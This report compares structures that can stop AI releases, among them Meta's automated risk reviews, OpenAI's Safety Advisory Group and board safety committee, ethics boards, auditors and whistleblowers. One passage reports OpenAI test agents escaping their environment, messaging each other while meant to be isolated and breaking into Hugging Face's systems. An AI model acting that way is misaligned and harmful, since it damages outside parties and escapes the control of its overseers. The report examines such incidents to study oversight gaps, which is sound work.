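At $2 a check, random checking cost the invented company about $670 per fault caught. With the risk filter, 20,000 checks still cost $40,000 but catch 1,800 faults, or about $22 each, not counting the filter. Even if careful review took ten minutes a file instead of three, the cost would rise to about $74 per fault caught, and the whole programme would cost about 13 cents per output.

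A company can also save money by choosing an AI system whose mistakes are easier to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. At a million outputs a year and $2 a check, the second system would need 96,000 fewer checks and save $192,000 a year.

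The objection is stronger where most outputs have serious consequences, because the company must still have people read them, even with a filter. If the assistant makes so many mistakes that officers must constantly correct it, the EDPS says the bank should deal with the risks before putting it into use. If the assistant is fairly accurate but the bank still can't afford to have officers read every refusal, it could let the assistant approve straightforward loans and have officers decide every other application, as they did before.

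## Who can stop a release

A loan officer can correct the assistant's wrong refusal of the electrician's loan, but she can't withdraw the assistant. If the bank should never have used it for small-business loans, someone has to stop or reverse the launch. That person has to know about the fault, be willing to act on it, and have the authority to do so.

Few companies report having bodies that could stop a release. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO survey, 3.8% of companies (about 113 of 2,972) reported an AI ethics committee, and 2.3% (about 68) reported a channel for staff to complain about AI. Some of these committees may be unable to stop a release.

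### Meta's risk reviewers

A company's own reviewers usually see the most before a launch because they can read the design documents and question the engineers. Managers appoint these reviewers and decide how much power they have. Meta's reviewers had something close to the authority to stop a release. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for NPR that new features could not reach users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp until risk assessors had approved them.

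NPR obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product teams would decide when a human review was needed.

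Meta replied that the changes would streamline decisions. It said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Automating low-risk decisions is a reasonable aim, since it gives reviewers more time for features that could endanger children. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, where many decisions are hard to call low-risk.

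The plan resembles the risk filter in the bank's output review, except that here the people supplying the information want to launch quickly. Suppose a company makes 50 seriously risky changes a year, and honest questionnaires would send 40 of them to a human reviewer. If product teams describe their work so favourably that half of those 40 slip past, reviewers see only 20, and the other 30 launch without human review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta's auditors could detect overly favourable answers by comparing a random sample of questionnaires with the actual products.

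Management can take away internal reviewers' power unless a law or regulator prevents it. Meta's agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires privacy reviews. The documents suggest that the plan would affect users in the EU less, because Meta's European headquarters would still make decisions about products there.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate.

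The group cannot stop a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on every launch and can accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A member who objects too often could therefore lose the position within a year, although no public evidence shows that this has happened.

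These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI had not updated them by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticises the company's restructuring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU requirements, refers readers to the same decision-making rules.

The advisory group also depends on the people who prepare its reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still exists.

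On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that around that time OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, put its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped much of the work on Astra until the work could meet stricter security rules. Some Astra training and testing that already met those rules continued.

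OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model the company's first to reach the Critical level and lists stronger protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself.

OpenAI evidently can slow itself down at considerable cost. But it had expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it in August. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had safeguards in place before the release, whichever document they were in. Still, it was choosing the standard for a model it was already waiting to launch, when a company has the most reason to choose a lenient one.

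OpenAI's announcement of the pause doesn't identify who ordered it. The advisory group may have insisted on it, or the chief executive may have decided alone, so the episode is weak evidence about the group's influence.

### A committee above the executives

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the company's executives, who can themselves overrule their advisers. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving a nonprofit in control of a new for-profit company. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that this committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models". It can do so even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.

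The committee has used its power at least twice. Not For Private Gain quotes the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. This is some of the best public evidence that a safety body has affected releases at a frontier developer. But we don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that Kolter had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, and the public learned of the delays only through the lawsuit.

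The committee is more independent than the advisory group, but not fully independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024, and its members have a legal duty to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety matters, not stockholders' financial interests. However, as of September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit's own stake in the company was worth nearly $200 billion, so it would lose about $2 billion if a delay reduced the company's value by 1%. Outsiders can't easily check whether the directors disregard such a loss when they make safety decisions.

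Access to information may be a bigger problem. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Kolter may attend the for-profit board's meetings and receives the same safety information as that board, but this won't help if executives don't tell the board about a problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several earlier opportunities to intervene. In May, staff noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but didn't understand why it mattered. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

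It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Its power to halt a release could not have prevented the damage, because the agents did it before OpenAI released the model. The committee also oversees development, so it might have been able to stop the tests, but only if someone had told it about them in time. Authority to stop the launch is probably enough for a loan assistant, but a company whose models can do harm during testing also needs someone who can stop the tests.

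### Outsiders on an ethics board

A company can also ask outsiders for advice through an ethics board. Google announced one on 26 March 2019, in Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google chose its eight members, who would discuss subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. The board's role was to make recommendations, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), so it would have had no authority to stop a release.

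Google's AI ethics council lasted nine days. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that one invited member declined within a week and that Google employees petitioned against another. On 4 April, Google wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council had planned to meet four times a year, so it probably never advised on a product.

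In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) attribute the failure of Google's AI ethics council partly to the company's choice of two controversial members. They suggest that a separate committee should usually choose a board's first members, and that the board should choose later members itself. The company shouldn't be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

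Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Better appointments wouldn't have saved the board, which had only two official meetings a year. A board can catch such a plan only if the company has a duty to notify it of new projects and the board can call a meeting itself. Axon paused the drone project as the members resigned, so the publicity may have influenced the company more than their advice could.

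Schuett and colleagues think a board whose decisions bind the company would probably reduce risk more than one that can only advise. An external board can get this power through a contract, but a court would at worst make the company pay for breaking the contract. If the penalty were $5 million and a delay would cost $20 million, a company that cared only about money would launch anyway.

The only board found to have binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. This report calls that output review. The board's power to restore a deleted post doesn't let it stop Meta from launching a new recommendation algorithm.

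An ethics board inside the company could get information more easily than an outside one, but management could disband it. Any board can also do harm if other teams rely on it and check less carefully themselves. This is especially likely if the board meets only for an afternoon and the product team treats its silence as approval.

### Internal and independent auditors

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues propose that a company's own auditors follow an AI system throughout its development. The auditors decide what to examine, identify who is involved, collect documents and test the system, then compare their findings with the company's principles. At the bank, they would start from "We treat every customer fairly" and ask who had decided to treat irregular income as a sign of risk. They could raise the problem in the first month, when it would still be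 easy to fix.

Internal auditors see a great deal but normally can't stop a launch, so they need to report to someone who can. Schuett and colleagues point out that directors are often part-time and rely on what management tells them, and that internal audit can be an independent ally. This helps much less if the head of lending can edit the auditors' report first, so the board should receive it directly and control the chief auditor's appointment and dismissal.

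Companies often choose and pay their independent auditors and decide what those auditors see. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, outsiders test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible".

An experiment on pollution audits suggests that who appoints and pays the auditors matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

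The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness. But the result is a good reason not to let developers choose their own auditors when Illinois begins requiring annual audits in 2028. Even an honest annual audit may come months after a launch. It can prevent a bad release only if the company, a regulator or a customer makes the release depend on the audit's findings.

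### Staff who speak up

An employee may know about a fault long before a committee does. Whistleblowers are hard to exclude because nobody appoints them, but they can't stop a release themselves. They have to persuade a director, a regulator or the public to act.

The best evidence that employees matter as a check on companies comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. By their count, employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the US financial regulator (7%). Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

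Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. It could take a case to the board of directors or advise the whistleblower on legal protection. This works only if employees know about the arrangement and trust the ethics board, and if at least one of its members has relevant experience. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a badly run channel could easily make things worse, for example by exposing the whistleblower.

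Under OpenAI's framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information. If leadership overrode the group, an employee could find out and raise a concern.

Whistleblower protection doesn't help if nobody recognises the problem. The OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May apparently had nothing to report, because they didn't yet know what the messages meant.

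### How the structures compare

| Structure | Independence | Access to information | Power to stop a release | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | Low, because managers appoint it | High | Only while management allows it | Mostly staff accounts |
| Ethics board | Higher if outsiders choose its members | Often low | Rare | A few cases, mostly failures |
| Board committee | Moderate, because directors may share the company's interests | Depends on executives | Yes, if its powers cover releases | Two formal delays at OpenAI, with few details |
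| Internal audit | Moderate if it reports to the board | High | Normally none | Apparently none for AI releases |
| Independent audit | High only if the company doesn't choose or pay the auditor | Whatever the law or contract allows | None, unless a release depends on the result | An experiment on pollution, not AI |
| Protected whistleblowing | High | Often detailed but partial | None | Studies of fraud, not AI releases |

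None of these structures combines high independence, good information and the power to act, so a company needs several that work together. The bank could have its internal auditors report directly to a board committee that can stop a release, and let loan officers contact that committee without going through the lending department.

It is unclear how much even a well-designed review committee would help. Nobody seems to have studied whether companies with such committees launch fewer harmful systems than similar companies without them. The number of launches a committee stops is a poor measure, because a committee that never stops one may be timid, or product teams may prepare carefully because they expect it to refuse. A better measure is how often the products it approved later caused harm. A bank could also test its committee by submitting a proposal with a serious fault planted in it,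 much as it tests its loan officers.

### The case against a veto

Executives and directors are legally responsible for the company, and a committee that can block a product without being accountable for the lost business may use its power carelessly. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist a binding ethics board for similar reasons, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can give such a board.

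Committees may also block useful products. People blame a committee for approving a harmful system but seldom for stopping a good one, because nobody sees the benefits it would have had. If the bank's committee blocked an assistant that was more accurate than the loan officers, the officers would refuse some electricians whom the assistant would have correctly approved, and those electricians would never know.

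The first objection is weaker if the veto belongs to a committee of directors, who have their own legal duties. At OpenAI, the committee's power to halt a release doesn't relieve executives of responsibility for what they do release. The objection is stronger against an outside ethics board. Schuett and colleagues mention a compromise in which the company's directors could override the ethics board by the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. If the directors also had to publish their reasons, the ethics board would be harder to ignore. It still wouldn't have full authority to stop a release, because directors with a financial interest could force the launch through.

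The objection about useful products is a good reason to start with a delay instead of a permanent ban. Suppose a committee reviews 100 launches, five of which would do serious harm. It stops three of the five and wrongly delays ten of the other 95. The committee is worthwhile if preventing one harmful launch outweighs about 3.3 unnecessary delays (10 divided by 3). Many harmful launches would meet that threshold if each delay lasted six weeks, but far fewer would if the committee permanently blocked all ten good products.

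So the bank's committee could have the power to hold any launch for six weeks, long enough for a proper fairness test, and to extend the hold if the lending department hasn't answered the committee's questions.
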